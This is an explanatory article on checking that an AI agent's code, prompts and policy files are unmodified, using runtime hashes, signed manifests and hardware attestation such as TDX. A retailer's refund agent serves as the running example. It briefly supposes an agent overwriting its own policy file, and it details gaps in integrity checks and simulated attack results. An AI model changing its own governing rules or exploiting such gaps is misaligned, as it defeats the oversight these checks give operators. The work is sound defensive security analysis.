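# Verifying that an AI agent's code is unmodified: runtime hashes, trusted hardware and simulated enclaves

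## What an agent consists of, and who might change it

Verifying the integrity of an AI agent's code means checking that the software that controls what the agent may do is the software somebody reviewed and approved. The company operating the agent may want that evidence for itself, a customer may want it before handing over data, and an auditor may want it months later. The tools come from ordinary computer security: hash functions, digital signatures, and processors that can sign a record of the code they load. Agents are harder to verify than ordinary software mainly because so much of what steers them is outside the compiled program, in text and settings that people edit often.

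### The parts of a running agent

Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues (2026) define an AI agent as software, typically long-running, that repeatedly perceives, plans and acts using a language model or another model, and that calls external tools which may read sensitive data or change a system. Their paper, *Use Cases and Properties for Integrating Remote Attestation with Secure Channel Protocols*, is a working draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that writes the internet's technical standards. They add that an agent's configuration (which model, which tools, which prompt template) can change independently of the program file, and usually changes more often than the platform underneath. In *Who Governs the Machine?*, Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) note that an agent may also run through many steps without coming back to a person, pass subtasks to other agents, and keep memory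 between sessions.

In a retailer's refund agent, for example, the model reads a customer's refund request and the order record, then requests a call to the payment tool if a refund looks due. A person must approve any refund above $100 before the payment goes out. Suppose a copy of this agent is identical except that the limit is $1,000. A customer who claims $640 would be paid at once by the copy, but would have to wait for a person's decision under the approved version.

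| Part | In the refund agent | Governing code? |
|---|---|---|
| Program around the model | Passes messages to the model, reads its replies, runs the tools | Yes |
| Policy rules and guardrails | The 100-dollar approval rule; a filter on outgoing messages | Yes |
| System prompt | The standing instructions that the model receives before any customer's message | Yes |
| Tool definitions | The list of actions the model may request, such as "look up order" and "issue refund" | Yes |
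| Model weights | The learned numbers that turn input text into output text | No, named separately |
| Memory | Notes kept from earlier conversations | No |
| Remote services | The payment processor, the order database, sometimes the model itself | No |

Governing code, then, means the parts that decide what the agent may do. The term excludes the weights because they change on a different schedule. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the model, the configured agent and the running process. A hash of the weights can identify the model, which stays stable until somebody retrains it. The configured agent includes the system prompt, persona file and tool permissions, all of which people can alter at any time. The running process may exist in thousands of simultaneous copies. Two deployments of the same weights count as the same model even if they behave differently,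 so a check on the weights alone would pass both versions of the refund agent. The paper also locates most identity-related weaknesses in the configuration.

Memory is designed to change with every conversation, so nobody can approve a fixed value for it in advance. Remote services run on other people's machines. The retailer can check the local file that names the payment processor, but it cannot check the processor's own code that way. Ordinary engineering choices determine which parts of the agent the retailer can check. If the program fetches the refund threshold from a remote database for each request, somebody can edit the threshold there without changing any local file. This example therefore assumes that the retailer keeps the threshold in a local policy file, which the program loads when it starts.

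Existing proposals cover these parts unevenly. *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, Morand and Liu, 2026) proposes a standard format in which an agent can present signed facts about itself. The format has fields for a digest of the model's weights and architecture and for a digest of the policy on permitted inputs. Prompts and tools could be added later. The 100-dollar rule doesn't clearly fit any of the fields, because it limits what goes out rather than what comes in. For a proprietary model behind a cloud service, the paper recommends an identifier that the checker can match against a statement from the provider, so the checker has to trust the provider about the weights. The proposal is an individual draft without IETF endorsement, and its February version was set to expire on 27 August 2026.

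### Digests and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns an input of almost any length into a short output of fixed length, the digest. NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2015), from the US standards institute, specifies a family of them with digests of 160 to 512 bits. One member, SHA-256, pads the input, cuts it into blocks of 512 bits and works through them in order, updating a running value of 256 bits at each block. The final running value is the digest. Write *H* for the function and apply it to both versions of the policy file:

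h1 = *H*(policy file with 100)

h2 = *H*(policy file with 1,000)

The extra zero changes at least one block, which changes the running value that every later step starts from, so h1 and h2 differ. NIST says only that this happens "with a very high probability", because there are more possible files than possible digests and some files must therefore share one. For an ideal function with 256-bit output, the chance that two given files share a digest is 1 in 2^256. The standard calls these functions secure because it is computationally infeasible to find an input that matches a given digest, or any two inputs with the same digest. An insider therefore has no practical way to make a policy file that contains 1,000 and still has the digest h1.

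A digest does not show what changed or how large or serious the change is, so anyone who wants to know has to compare the files. Raising the threshold to 101 dollars produces a mismatch, and so does adding a blank line at the end of the file. Messous and colleagues therefore define their digests over a canonical serialization, meaning one agreed way of writing the content as bytes, so that formatting differences do not cause a mismatch between two copies of the same policy.

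The comparison also needs a reference value, which is the digest of the approved file. A reviewer at the retailer reads the policy file, approves it and publishes h1 as the reference value. A checker must then be sure that the published value came from the reviewer, since whoever typed in the extra zero might also have published h2. Digital signatures address this problem. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) describes a procedure in which the signer keeps a private key secret and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The signer usually signs a digest rather than the whole file. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a valid signature gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. Both assurances depend on the private key staying secret. Neither covers the quality of what was signed, so a careless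 reviewer who signs the file with 1,000 in it makes h2 the approved value.

### Measurements, challenges and roles

The simplest way to check the agent that is actually running is a runtime integrity hash. Software computes the agent's digest when the agent starts or while it works, and compares it with the reference value. If the agent's own program computes the digest, an altered program can return h1 whatever the policy file contains. A measurement is therefore defined more strictly, as a digest recorded by something other than the code being measured.

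The standard vocabulary for this comes from Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, which the IETF published in January 2023 as RFC 9334. They describe three main roles:

- The attester is the system in question. It produces evidence about its own state, such as signed measurements.
- The verifier appraises that evidence against reference values and a policy, and issues a result.
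- The relying party uses the result to decide something, for instance whether to grant access.

For the refund agent, the attester is the machine it runs on. The verifier could be a service at an auditing firm that holds h1, and the relying party could be the payment processor, which would release money only after a good result. Mihalcea and colleagues list a similar case, in which an agent must supply fresh evidence of its state before a remote service authorises a high-privilege action. An endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches for the attester's ability to measure and sign, and a reference value provider supplies the approved values. One organisation may hold several of these roles. If the retailer runs the agent, the verifier and the payment system, the arrangement can still catch mistakes and intruders, but an outside customer gets little more than the retailer's assurance.

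Birkholz and colleagues distinguish two environments inside the attester, one that takes and signs measurements and one that is measured. The two must be isolated enough that the measured environment cannot forge evidence about itself. The measuring environment can itself be measured through a chain in which each component measures the next before starting it: code in read-only memory measures the program that starts the operating system, that program measures the operating system's core, and the core can then measure an application. The chain must begin with a root of trust, a component that produces no evidence about itself and that the verifier has to trust, usually because the manufacturer vouches for it.

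Genuine evidence can also be out of date. A machine could store a signed measurement from Monday, when the policy file contained 100, and present it on Friday, after somebody had changed the figure. To prevent this, the verifier sends an unpredictable number, called a nonce, which the attester must sign together with the measurements. A signature that covers the nonce shows that the attester signed after the verifier sent the challenge, but the measurements may be older. Birkholz and colleagues point out that an attester may sign values it recorded long before, at start-up, and that its state can change immediately after it produces the evidence. If the machine measures the policy file at start-up on Monday and an intruder changes the threshold in the running program on Wednesday, a challenge on Thursday could still return a correctly signed h1. Mihalcea and colleagues therefore include repeated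 attestation, which provides new evidence during a long connection, among the properties they want from a protocol, though repeating the request helps only if the attester measures again.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is hardware that gives the measured code a protected place to run. Otsuka and colleagues describe it as an isolated region where the operating system, the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) and even the hardware's owner cannot reach the code, and where the processor keeps data encrypted in memory. Technologies such as Intel's SGX and TDX provide these regions. An enclave is one such region, holding either a single program or a whole virtual machine. In remote attestation, a distant verifier checks a quote, the signed document that carries the enclave's measurements. Whether the protection holds against the machine's owner is contested. Mihalcea and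 colleagues warn that a valid attestation means only that the evidence is authentic and correctly signed, and that the relying party still needs a policy on which measurements to accept.

### Five sources of change

Whether each of these mechanisms is worth using depends on who might change the 100 to 1,000. Five candidates follow, roughly in order of how deep into the system they reach.

1. Someone who alters files before delivery. This could be a developer, an intruder on the server that builds the software, or a supplier of one of its libraries. The agent arrives at the retailer with the wrong figure already in place. If the change comes before the reviewer computes the digest and the reviewer misses it, h2 becomes the reference value and every later check passes. Records of how and from what a team built its software address this directly. Otsuka and colleagues point to SLSA and Sigstore,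 two schemes for such records, and Messous and colleagues include a field that refers to a list of the agent's software components.

2. A user, or the agent itself, with rights to edit files but not the checker. A support employee might raise the threshold to clear a backlog. An agent with a tool for writing files might overwrite its own policy file, through error or because a malicious message steered it there. The program that computes the digest and the stored value of h1 both stay out of reach.

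3. The host operator, meaning whoever has administrator rights on the machine where the agent runs. That may be the retailer's own staff, a hosting company, or an intruder who has obtained the same rights. A host operator can edit the policy file and, on an ordinary machine, the local checker and any reference value stored beside it. Birkholz and colleagues class separation by the operating system, with restricted administrator access, as minimal protection, and they note that in many cases a device's owner or user must be unable to modify the measuring environment or extract its keys.

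4. A person with physical access to the machine, such as a data-centre technician, or the retailer itself if the server stands in its own back office. Physical possession makes a number of attacks possible, Birkholz and colleagues write, so a verifier may reasonably trust a device on secure premises and refuse the same model in a stranger's hands. Resistance to tampering with the chip itself belongs to their highest tier of protection and takes specialised hardware.

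5. The chip maker or cloud provider, which controls the root of trust. A verifier that accepts a manufacturer's signature has to trust that manufacturer, including the factory process that puts signing keys into devices. If that process fails, Birkholz and colleagues warn, attackers can forge evidence. A quote could then carry h1 for a machine that runs the version with h2.

One party can occupy several of these positions. A cloud provider that rents out the machine, for example, may have administrator rights, physical access and control of the signing key. Which sources matter also depends on who is asking. A retailer worried about its own support staff faces the second source, while a customer worried about the retailer faces the third and perhaps the fourth. A message that gets the model to issue a bad refund belongs to none of the five if it changes no files.

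People disagree about which of these people to worry about, and this leads to three positions. Supporters of hashes checked in software argue that most unwanted changes come from people or agents who can edit files but not the checker, and that comparing digests catches those changes on any machine with little computation. Supporters of hardware attestation argue that evidence is of little use to an outsider if the host operator can forge it, so the signature must come from a key the operator cannot reach. Supporters of simulated enclaves, which offer a TEE's interface without its hardware protection or genuine signing key, argue that a team can build and test the whole checking procedure on ordinary machines before it depends on special hardware.

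## The case for hashes checked in software

A retailer that mainly worries about its own mistakes, its support staff and the agent itself can detect a changed refund limit without special hardware. It needs a list of the files that matter, an approved digest for each, and a program that starts the agent only if every file matches its digest. The check works equally well on prompts, policy files and compiled programs.

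### From a list of files to a refusal to run

For the refund agent, the procedure has six steps.

1. List the components. The list, called a manifest, names every piece of governing code, including the libraries that the program loads and the code behind each tool definition. The model weights get their own entry. Nobody checks a file that is missing from the manifest, so the agent should load only files that are on it.
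2. Put each component in a canonical form. Program files stay as they are. For the policy file, the retailer fixes one order of fields, one text encoding and one way of writing numbers.
3. Hash each component. This gives a table of names and digests, with h1 next to the policy file. The names are needed because a bare set of digests would still match if somebody swapped the contents of two files.
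4. Sign the list. The reviewer signs the whole manifest with a private key that never touches the agent's machine. One signature then covers the combination, so last month's policy with this month's prompt is a mismatch even if a reviewer once approved each of them. The manifest also needs a version number or an expiry date. Otherwise somebody could bring back last year's agent along with last year's validly signed manifest.
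5. Recompute. When the agent starts, or before each request, the checker verifies the reviewer's signature, hashes every component again and compares the results with the manifest.
6. Refuse to run on a mismatch. If somebody has changed 100 to 1,000, the checker gets h2 where the manifest has h1, and the agent does not start. The customer who wants $640 waits until somebody restores the approved file. A checker that only logged a warning would let the payment through.

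Programmers already use hashes to check software libraries. A package lockfile records the digest of each library a project uses, and the installer stops if a downloaded library doesn't match. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) applies the same method to the written definitions that configure coding agents. The installer recomputes the SHA-256 digest of each definition it fetches and aborts if the digest is wrong.

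The same system shows why step 4 puts the key somewhere else. By default, the software stamps its lockfile using a key derived from the lockfile's location on the machine. The stamp catches accidental edits and badly merged files, but according to the paper, a hostile process running under the same user account can read the key and forge a valid stamp.

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source package of controls for agents, includes a component called IntegrityVerifier. According to Microsoft's *Tutorial 18 — Compliance Verification & Attestation*, it hashes the source files of 15 modules that enforce the toolkit's rules and compares the hashes with a file of digests that the developer generated from a known-good copy. The tutorial's example of what this should catch is a policy engine edited to always return "allow".

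IntegrityVerifier also hashes the bytecode of four critical functions. Bytecode is the compiled form of a function that Python, the toolkit's language, executes. One part of a running Python program can replace another part's functions in memory without changing any file. Such a replacement would change the digest of the bytecode but not the digest of the source file.

The refund agent would still need more than this default list. The 15 modules are the toolkit's own code, so they may include the code that applies a limit, but not the retailer's file that sets the limit at 100. A bytecode digest covers a function's instructions, but not a limit held in memory as data. If the developer supplies no file of digests, the verifier confirms that the modules exist but skips the comparison, and it can still report a pass. The toolkit also gives a separate compliance grade, from A to F. In basic mode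 this grade depends only on whether ten components can be imported, so an A shows that the controls are installed, but not whether anyone has altered them.

### NVIDIA's digest-verified blueprints

NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs agents built on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment that restricts their access to files and the network. A separate NVIDIA program, OpenShell, provides the sandbox and enforces its rules. People can install NemoClaw today, but NVIDIA labels it alpha software. It has been available as an early preview since 16 March 2026, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*.

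NemoClaw takes its settings from a blueprint, a versioned package that supplies the sandbox definition, default policies and setup instructions, according to NVIDIA's *How NemoClaw Works*. NVIDIA's *Architecture* says that at launch, NemoClaw locates the blueprint, checks that its version is compatible and compares its digest with the expected value. It then works out which resources to create, creates them and reports the result. If the digest does not match, the launch fails before any part of the sandbox exists, as NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Runtime Uses Digest-Verified Blueprints for Tamper-Proof Agent Configurations?* (2026) explains.

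The policy file is part of the blueprint, so one digest covers both the rules and the setup code. NVIDIA's *Which Agent Stack Uses Supply-Chain-Verified Blueprint Artifacts for Secure Setup?* (2026) describes a related precaution for the sandbox image, the bundle of files from which the sandbox starts. NVIDIA refers to the image by its digest, which identifies only that image, because a publisher can point a label such as "latest" at a different image at any time. An automatic test blocks any proposed code change that would go back to a label. The blueprint check would not detect a change made before somebody set the expected digest, so the page's claim that it detects tampering "at any point in the distribution pipeline" is too broad.

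The digest also describes the blueprint only at launch, and some of the rules can change afterwards. When the agent tries to reach an unlisted internet address, OpenShell blocks the request and asks the operator. If the operator approves, OpenShell adds the address to the running policy, where it remains until someone destroys and recreates the sandbox, even if the sandbox restarts, according to NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs*. After a month of approvals, the sandbox may allow many addresses that the verified blueprint did not. For the agent's own configuration file, NVIDIA's *Understand Runtime Changes* recommends commands that update the file and its integrity hash together. This avoids false alarms after legitimate changes, but a matching hash then shows only that someone used the commands to make the change, not who did.

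NemoClaw also uses a runtime integrity hash in the stricter sense. A network rule can restrict access to named programs, so that, for example, only the version-control program git can reach GitHub. OpenShell computes a SHA-256 digest of each calling program when it makes its first request and uses that digest as the reference value. If somebody then replaces the program while the sandbox is running, OpenShell denies the next request. The check can't detect a replacement made before the first request, because the reference value would be the replacement's own digest.

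### How often to check

A check at launch says little about an agent that has been running for three weeks. Suppose the checker runs every *T* seconds, and somebody changes the refund limit at a random moment and restores it *d* seconds later. The wait from the change to the next check is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *T*. The checker catches the change if that wait is no longer than *d*, so for *d* below *T*:

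P(caught) = *d* / *T*

With a check every 60 seconds, a change that lasts 6 seconds has a 10% chance of being caught. At least one check will run during any change that lasts 60 seconds or more. If nobody restores the limit, the checker finds the change after 30 seconds on average (*T*/2) and after 60 seconds at worst. On average, an agent that issues a refund every 10 seconds would issue about three under the wrong limit before the checker finds the change.

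Repeating the short change raises the chance of being caught at least once. If someone makes *n* changes at independent random moments, that chance is 1 − (1 − *d*/*T*)^*n*. With the same figures, the chance passes one half at the seventh change and 90% at the 22nd.

The assumption that a change starts at a random moment suits accidents better than deliberate acts, because a person who knows the checker's timetable can time a change to fall between checks. Irregular checks remove that advantage. If the gaps between checks follow an exponential distribution with mean *T*, the time since the last check doesn't help predict the next one. The chance of catching the change is then 1 − e^(−*d*/*T*) whenever it starts, or 9.5% in the example. But the average time to find a lasting change rises from *T*/2 to *T*.

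Checking before every request avoids most of this arithmetic, because a limit that someone changes and restores between two requests affects no refund. But the program has to use exactly what it checked. It should read the policy file once, hash that copy and take the limit from it. Rehashing the file on disk does not test a limit already loaded into memory.

Whether a component can be checked at every request depends on its size. At an assumed hashing speed of 500 megabytes per second, hashing a 10-kilobyte system prompt takes 20 microseconds, while hashing 100 gigabytes of model weights takes more than three minutes. A retailer could reasonably check the policy file, prompt and tool definitions at every request and the weights only when it loads them.

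### A test against attacks: Agent Trust Infrastructure

Few measurements exist of how well such checks stop attacks. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) note that Microsoft has not yet published attack-success figures for its toolkit's enforcement layer, and they found none for the other open-source tools they examined. They built their own system and attacked it in a simulation.

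ATI is a checkpoint outside the language model, in about 350 lines of Python, with five groups of checks:

- Identity: the request carries a valid signature from the sending agent's key.
- Trust: an accepted organisation has vouched for that key with an unexpired certificate, a signed statement of whose key it is.
- Attestation: the agent's model, a designated tool and the digest of its system prompt match values recorded when somebody set the agent up.
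- Policy: each database read or write obeys fixed rules, such as a ban on writing to another organisation's records.
- Accountability: a signed log records each allowed action.

ATI's "attestation" is a set of comparisons made inside one program. It is looser than the remote attestation of RFC 9334 because, in the experiment, nobody signs any evidence and no remote verifier appraises it.

The simulated federation had eight organisations, each with the same five agents for admissions, financial aid, the registrar, advising and outside contact. Nguyen and Husain spread them over six software frameworks for building agents, although the attack trials used only two of the organisations. They wrote 14 attack cases and planned 75 trials of each, with five wordings run three times on each of five models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B). Five judge models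 read each trial and decided by majority whether the system had stopped the attack. Nguyen and Husain then switched on one group of checks at a time to measure what each group added.

Three of the attacks changed the agent itself. The table gives the share of trials in which the system stopped each one.

| Attack | No defence | Identity and trust checks | Attestation checks added |
|---|---|---|---|
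| Somebody swaps the model | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Somebody tampers with a tool | 79% | 81% | 100% |
| Somebody alters the system prompt | 27% | 27% (filled in, not measured) | 100% |

The swapped model is the clearest of the three cases. The replacement, GPT-3.5-Turbo, did the job it was given, so nothing in the agent's behaviour showed the swap, and only a comparison with the approved model could reveal it. With the altered prompt, some models refused the added instruction and others followed it, which accounts for the 27%. Most models already refused to go along with the tampered tool.

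The 19-point gain for the tampered tool is weak evidence for the check, because results for some attacks that no check targeted also rose or fell by 10 to 25 points between runs, and Nguyen and Husain treat swings of that size as noise. The better reason to credit the check is that it is ordinary code and refuses the request before the model runs, whatever the model or the wording. Since each attack also altered the item that the check compares, one should expect a result close to 100%. The result shows that the comparison works and that the models' own caution is a poor substitute for it, but not how many real intrusions would alter one of those items.

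Over all 14 cases, the share of attacks stopped rose from 43% with no defence to 84% with the four groups of blocking checks. Nguyen and Husain did not run three of these cases in full: expired certificates, certificates from the wrong organisation and altered prompts. For those, they ran only the undefended version and the step designed to stop the attack, and inferred the other values from how the checks work. In the 11 cases they ran in full, the share rose from 40% to 80%. For prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in the agent's data mislead it, the share stayed at about 52% because these attacks change none of the checked items.

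The judging has weaknesses too. Four of the five judge models were also being tested, so a model could grade its own transcripts. The judges agreed on 96% of votes, which limits the effect of one biased judge, but models can make the same mistakes. Three of the models returned empty or rate-limited answers, so some undefended trials may have been scored on empty replies.

The checks did not interfere with ordinary work. The agents completed 91% of harmless tasks without ATI and 92% with it, over 90 trials each. On a laptop, all the checks for a request with one tool call took about 174 microseconds, mostly to verify signatures. That adds roughly 0.02% to a one-second model call. The attestation checks took 0.2 microseconds, excluding the time to hash the system prompt. By the estimate above, hashing it would take perhaps a hundred times as long as the rest of the attestation check, which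 is still negligible next to the model call.

The short time also indicates that the remaining comparisons are shallow. Nothing can read a model's weights in 0.2 microseconds, so the check must compare some label for the model. It identifies the tool by module and function name. If an insider rewrote the body of the refund agent's "issue refund" function but kept its name, this kind of check would pass, whereas a digest of the function's code would not match. ATI also checks only once, when a request enters the federation, so it does not check agents that the request reaches later. The checks run in the same process as the agent, so they can catch a change made by ordinary software but cannot guarantee catching one made by someone who controls the machine.

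Nguyen and Husain have also released a package that takes the idea further, though their results come from the simulation, not the package. The caller's organisation writes the approved model, tool list and prompt digest into the agent's identity token, a signed credential. Each request includes a signed report of what the agent is running now, which the receiving organisation compares with the token. The payment processor could refuse the refund agent's request if the agent's prompt had changed, a check that Nguyen and Husain could not find in the other open-source tools. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) proposes a similar method, which publishes a digest of the agent's list of skills alongside its certificate. But in ATI's package, the machine that runs the calling agent produces the report. An attacker who has compromised that machine can send the approved prompt digest while running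 another prompt, and the receiver cannot tell.

### Logs as evidence after the fact

An auditor who arrives in October cannot rerun a check from June. A log can preserve what the agent did, provided that nobody can quietly rewrite it, and a hash chain makes rewriting visible. Each entry contains a record *r* and a digest that also covers the digest before it:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*r*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

If somebody later changes the $640 refund in entry 40 to $64, the entry's digest changes and no longer matches the value that went into entry 41. To hide the edit, they would have to recompute every later digest. That is easy if the digests are the only protection, because anyone who can write to the file can also run the hash function. So ATI also signs each entry.

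An ATI entry records which agent made the request, which model acted, the time, the tool and a digest of the tool's arguments. An auditor who has the order record can hash the supposed arguments, including the amount, and compare the result with the logged digest, so the log need not store the arguments in readable form. In a short test, Nguyen and Husain altered each of these fields in turn, and the verification step detected every change. It did not detect the deletion of entries from the end, since nothing recorded how long the log should be. Whoever holds the organisation's signing key can also write a different history that passes verification. Nguyen and Husain suggest independent witnesses or outside copies as remedies. If the retailer sent its latest digest to an auditing firm every hour, the firm would notice if the log became shorter or its entries no longer produced that digest.

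The digest of the policy file would be the most useful field for the refund limit. The auditor could use it to find every refund the agent issued under h2. ATI's log does not yet include even the digest of the system prompt, although Nguyen and Husain say it would fit.

A log does not prevent tampering. Diagrid, whose Catalyst service signs each step of an agent's run, writes in *How does Catalyst's verifiability differ from runtime attestation or trusted execution environments?* that the signatures do not stop anyone from manipulating the agent, and that the manipulation becomes detectable only if the resulting steps look abnormal. A $640 refund made without a person's approval would appear in such a log as a genuine step, and would look wrong only to a reader who knew that the limit was supposed to be $100.

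### Which changes these methods catch

Software checks are strongest against users and agents that can edit files but cannot touch the checker. If the support employee raises the limit or the agent overwrites its own policy file, the next check finds a mismatch. But not all of these systems keep the checker out of reach. The lockfile stamp fails against a process running under the same user account, and ATI's simulated checks share a process with the agent. OpenShell enforces its network rules from a gateway outside the sandbox, which is safer. A retailer with an ordinary server could get much of the same benefit by running the checker under a separate account, with a manifest that the agent's account can read but not write.

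The manifest protects against people who alter files before delivery, but only once the reviewer has signed it. If somebody changes a file on its way from the reviewer to the server, the file will not match the manifest. For earlier changes, the retailer needs records of how developers built the software. Microsoft (2026) publishes such records for its toolkit and fixes the versions of its build tools' dependencies by digest.

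The host operator can use administrator rights to alter the checker and its reports, as can someone with physical access who gains the same control. Software checks don't rely on a signing key in the chip, so the theft of such a key would not weaken them, but they offer no defence against a chip maker or cloud provider that abuses its control of the machine.

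## The case for attestation by hardware

On an ordinary server, the retailer's administrator can make the checker report h1 no matter what limit the refund agent is using. Hardware attestation aims to prevent this. A component outside the agent records the measurements, and the machine signs them with a key that the host operator is not supposed to have. The payment processor can then check the signed record without trusting the administrator, as long as nobody with physical access to the chip has extracted the key.

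### From a security chip to a whole virtual machine

The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is an early form of this arrangement. It is a small chip with its own signing key and a set of registers that software can add to but not overwrite until the machine restarts. It supports measured boot, in which each start-up program adds the digest of the next one to a register before handing over control. The TPM signs the register values on request. Kurtz and Krawiecka trace the attestation of agents back to the TPM and to Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX).

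A TPM records what the machine loaded but does not protect it afterwards. An administrator could start the approved refund agent, let the TPM record the right digests, and then change the limit in the agent's memory. SGX addresses this by running a single program in an enclave, whose memory the processor keeps confidential and intact, according to *Flexible remote attestation of pre-SNP SEV VMs using SGX enclaves* (2023). But SGX spread slowly, which Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, blame on its complicated development model, limited software compatibility and slow performance.

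Confidential virtual machines protect a complete virtual machine instead of one program. Intel's version is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Their advantage, according to *PAL*M* (2026), is that they can run an unmodified operating system. A refund agent that needs Python, a container program and dozens of libraries can therefore run in one without being rewritten. But all of this software is then inside the protected region, so somebody has to measure it and decide whether to trust it.

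*Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) divides what an attestation can cover into four levels, from the physical processor through the platform's firmware to the virtual machine and, ideally, the programs in it. A quote that stops at the second level shows that the processor is genuine and its firmware is in a known state, but contains no information about the refund limit.

### The extend operation

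A machine has only a few registers but may load dozens of components, so each register has to summarise a whole sequence. Software cannot set such a register to a chosen value. It can only extend it:

*R*_new = *H*(*R*_old ∥ *d*)

Here *d* is the digest of the next component and ∥ joins two values end to end. Suppose a machine starts in three steps: firmware, then the operating system's kernel, then the refund agent, with digests *d*₁, *d*₂ and *d*₃. The register starts at zero:

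*R*₁ = *H*(0 ∥ *d*₁)

*R*₂ = *H*(*R*₁ ∥ *d*₂)

*R*₃ = *H*(*R*₂ ∥ *d*₃)

A verifier that has the three approved digests repeats the calculation and compares the result with the signed *R*₃.

Suppose an intruder replaces the kernel with an altered one, whose digest is *d*₂′. The firmware measures the kernel before starting it, so the register already contains *R*₂′ = *H*(*R*₁ ∥ *d*₂′) when the altered kernel begins to run. The kernel cannot erase that value. To hide the change, it would need some *x* for which *H*(*R*₂′ ∥ *x*) = *R*₃, and a secure hash function makes such an *x* infeasible to find.

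The register protects the order of measurements in the same way. If the machine measured the kernel first and the firmware second, the register would contain *H*(*H*(0 ∥ *d*₂) ∥ *d*₁), which differs from *R*₂ unless somebody has found two inputs with the same digest. Leaving out or repeating a step also changes the result.

The final value doesn't show which step differed, so the machine also supplies an event log that lists the digests in order. The log needs no protection of its own, because replaying an edited log would not produce the value in the register. But the first measurement has to come from the hardware or from code the verifier already trusts, because altered firmware could start the altered kernel and still record *d*₂.

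### One TDX quote, from launch to verdict

Suppose the retailer runs the refund agent in a TDX virtual machine, and the payment processor wants evidence before it accepts refund orders. The description of signing below follows Schambach and colleagues, and the description of the registers follows zkSecurity (2025), a firm that audited a TDX-based system called dstack.

1. Launch. The host asks the TDX module, a program from Intel that the processor runs in a protected mode, to create the virtual machine. The module hashes the machine's initial contents, mainly its firmware, into a register called MRTD. This value cannot change after launch.
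2. Boot. Four runtime registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3, start empty, and the software extends them as it loads. In dstack, RTMR0 covers the virtual hardware, RTMR1 the kernel, RTMR2 the kernel's start-up parameters and RTMR3 the application.
3. Challenge. The payment processor sends a nonce. Software inside the virtual machine creates a fresh key pair for the connection, then puts a digest of the nonce and the public key into a 64-byte data field that the caller can fill as it likes.
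4. Report. The TDX module writes a report with MRTD, the four registers, the data field, the firmware's security version and a set of flags.
5. Signature. The virtual machine passes the report to the quoting enclave, a small Intel program that runs on the same computer but outside the virtual machine. It signs the report with an attestation key, and the signed report is the quote. The retailer's administrator can carry the quote to the payment processor or throw it away, but cannot sign a different one.
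6. Certificates. A second key, the Provisioning Certification Key, vouches for the attestation key. Intel vouches for that second key. The chain ends at Intel's root public key, which the payment processor already has.

The payment processor, acting as verifier, then makes five checks:

- Signature. Every signature in the chain has to be valid, up to Intel's root, and Intel must not have revoked any of the certificates.
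- Firmware version. An old version may have a known flaw, so the verifier compares the reported one with the latest that Intel has published.
- Debug status. One of the flags marks a machine in debug mode, whose memory the host can read and change. The flag is separate from the measurements, so a debug machine can have all the right digests. A verifier that compares only digests would accept it.
- Reference values. MRTD and the four registers must match the approved values. For RTMR3 the verifier usually replays the event log.
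- Data field. The verifier recomputes the digest from its own nonce and the public key of the connection.

The last check ties the quote to the connection by confirming that the connection's private key belongs to the measured machine. Without it, zkSecurity warns, an attacker could attach a genuine quote to a different key pair, and the payment processor would open a secure connection to the attacker. The software library *shade-attestation 0.2.0*, documented on Docs.rs, also checks that the quote comes from a processor on an accepted list, rather than from any genuine Intel chip.

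The verifier also has to decide who checks Intel's signature. Phala, which develops dstack, offers an online service that does this. A payment processor that uses the service has to trust Phala to report the result correctly, but it can avoid this by running the same check on its own computers.

Huang, Kao and colleagues point out in *EXIA* that even after every check has passed, an attacker who exploits a memory error in the running agent can change what it does without changing any recorded digest. They therefore apply the running digest to inputs as well. Everything that enters the enclave from outside extends the digest, and a verifier that knows the inputs can work out the correct value. This slowed the training of a small language model by 0.47%, and inference with two image-recognition networks by 0.5% to 18.3%. But it works only if the verifier knows every input, so it suits training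 on a published dataset much better than a refund agent whose customers can write anything.

### How a container's configuration enters a register

In *Dstack*, Zhou, Wang and Yin (2025) describe software that packages ordinary containers for TDX. All three work for Phala, so the audit by zkSecurity, which Phala commissioned, is a useful second account. A container bundles a program with its libraries and is built from an image. A developer writes a short text file, called a Compose file, that lists the containers to run, and dstack puts this file and some settings of its own into a larger configuration file.

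While the virtual machine starts, dstack computes the compose-hash, which is the SHA-256 digest of the configuration file. It then extends RTMR3 with a series of events: a start marker, the application's identifier, the compose-hash, an identifier for this copy of the application, and an end marker. It asks for secret keys only after that. According to Phala, each event's digest covers the event's type, name and content, so a verifier can't mistake an identifier for a compose-hash.

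The retailer could put the refund agent's policy file inside the container image and have the Compose file refer to the image by its digest. Raising the limit from 100 to 1,000 would then change the digest, and the Compose file would have to name the new one. That would change the compose-hash and therefore RTMR3, so the payment processor would detect a mismatch even though it has never seen the policy file.

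This chain breaks if the Compose file asks for an image by a label such as "latest" instead of its digest, because the image can then change without changing the compose-hash. Settings supplied from outside are another gap. The configuration file lists the names of the environment variables (settings that a program reads when it starts) that the operator may supply, but not their values. dstack also accepts an optional file of application settings, which none of the events in zkSecurity's list covers. A retailer that kept the refund limit in either place could change it and still produce an identical quote.

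The application's identifier can also mislead a verifier. By default it is derived from the digest of the configuration file, so it looks like a measurement, but it stays the same when the developer updates the file. A verifier that checks only the identifier would therefore accept the version with the higher limit.

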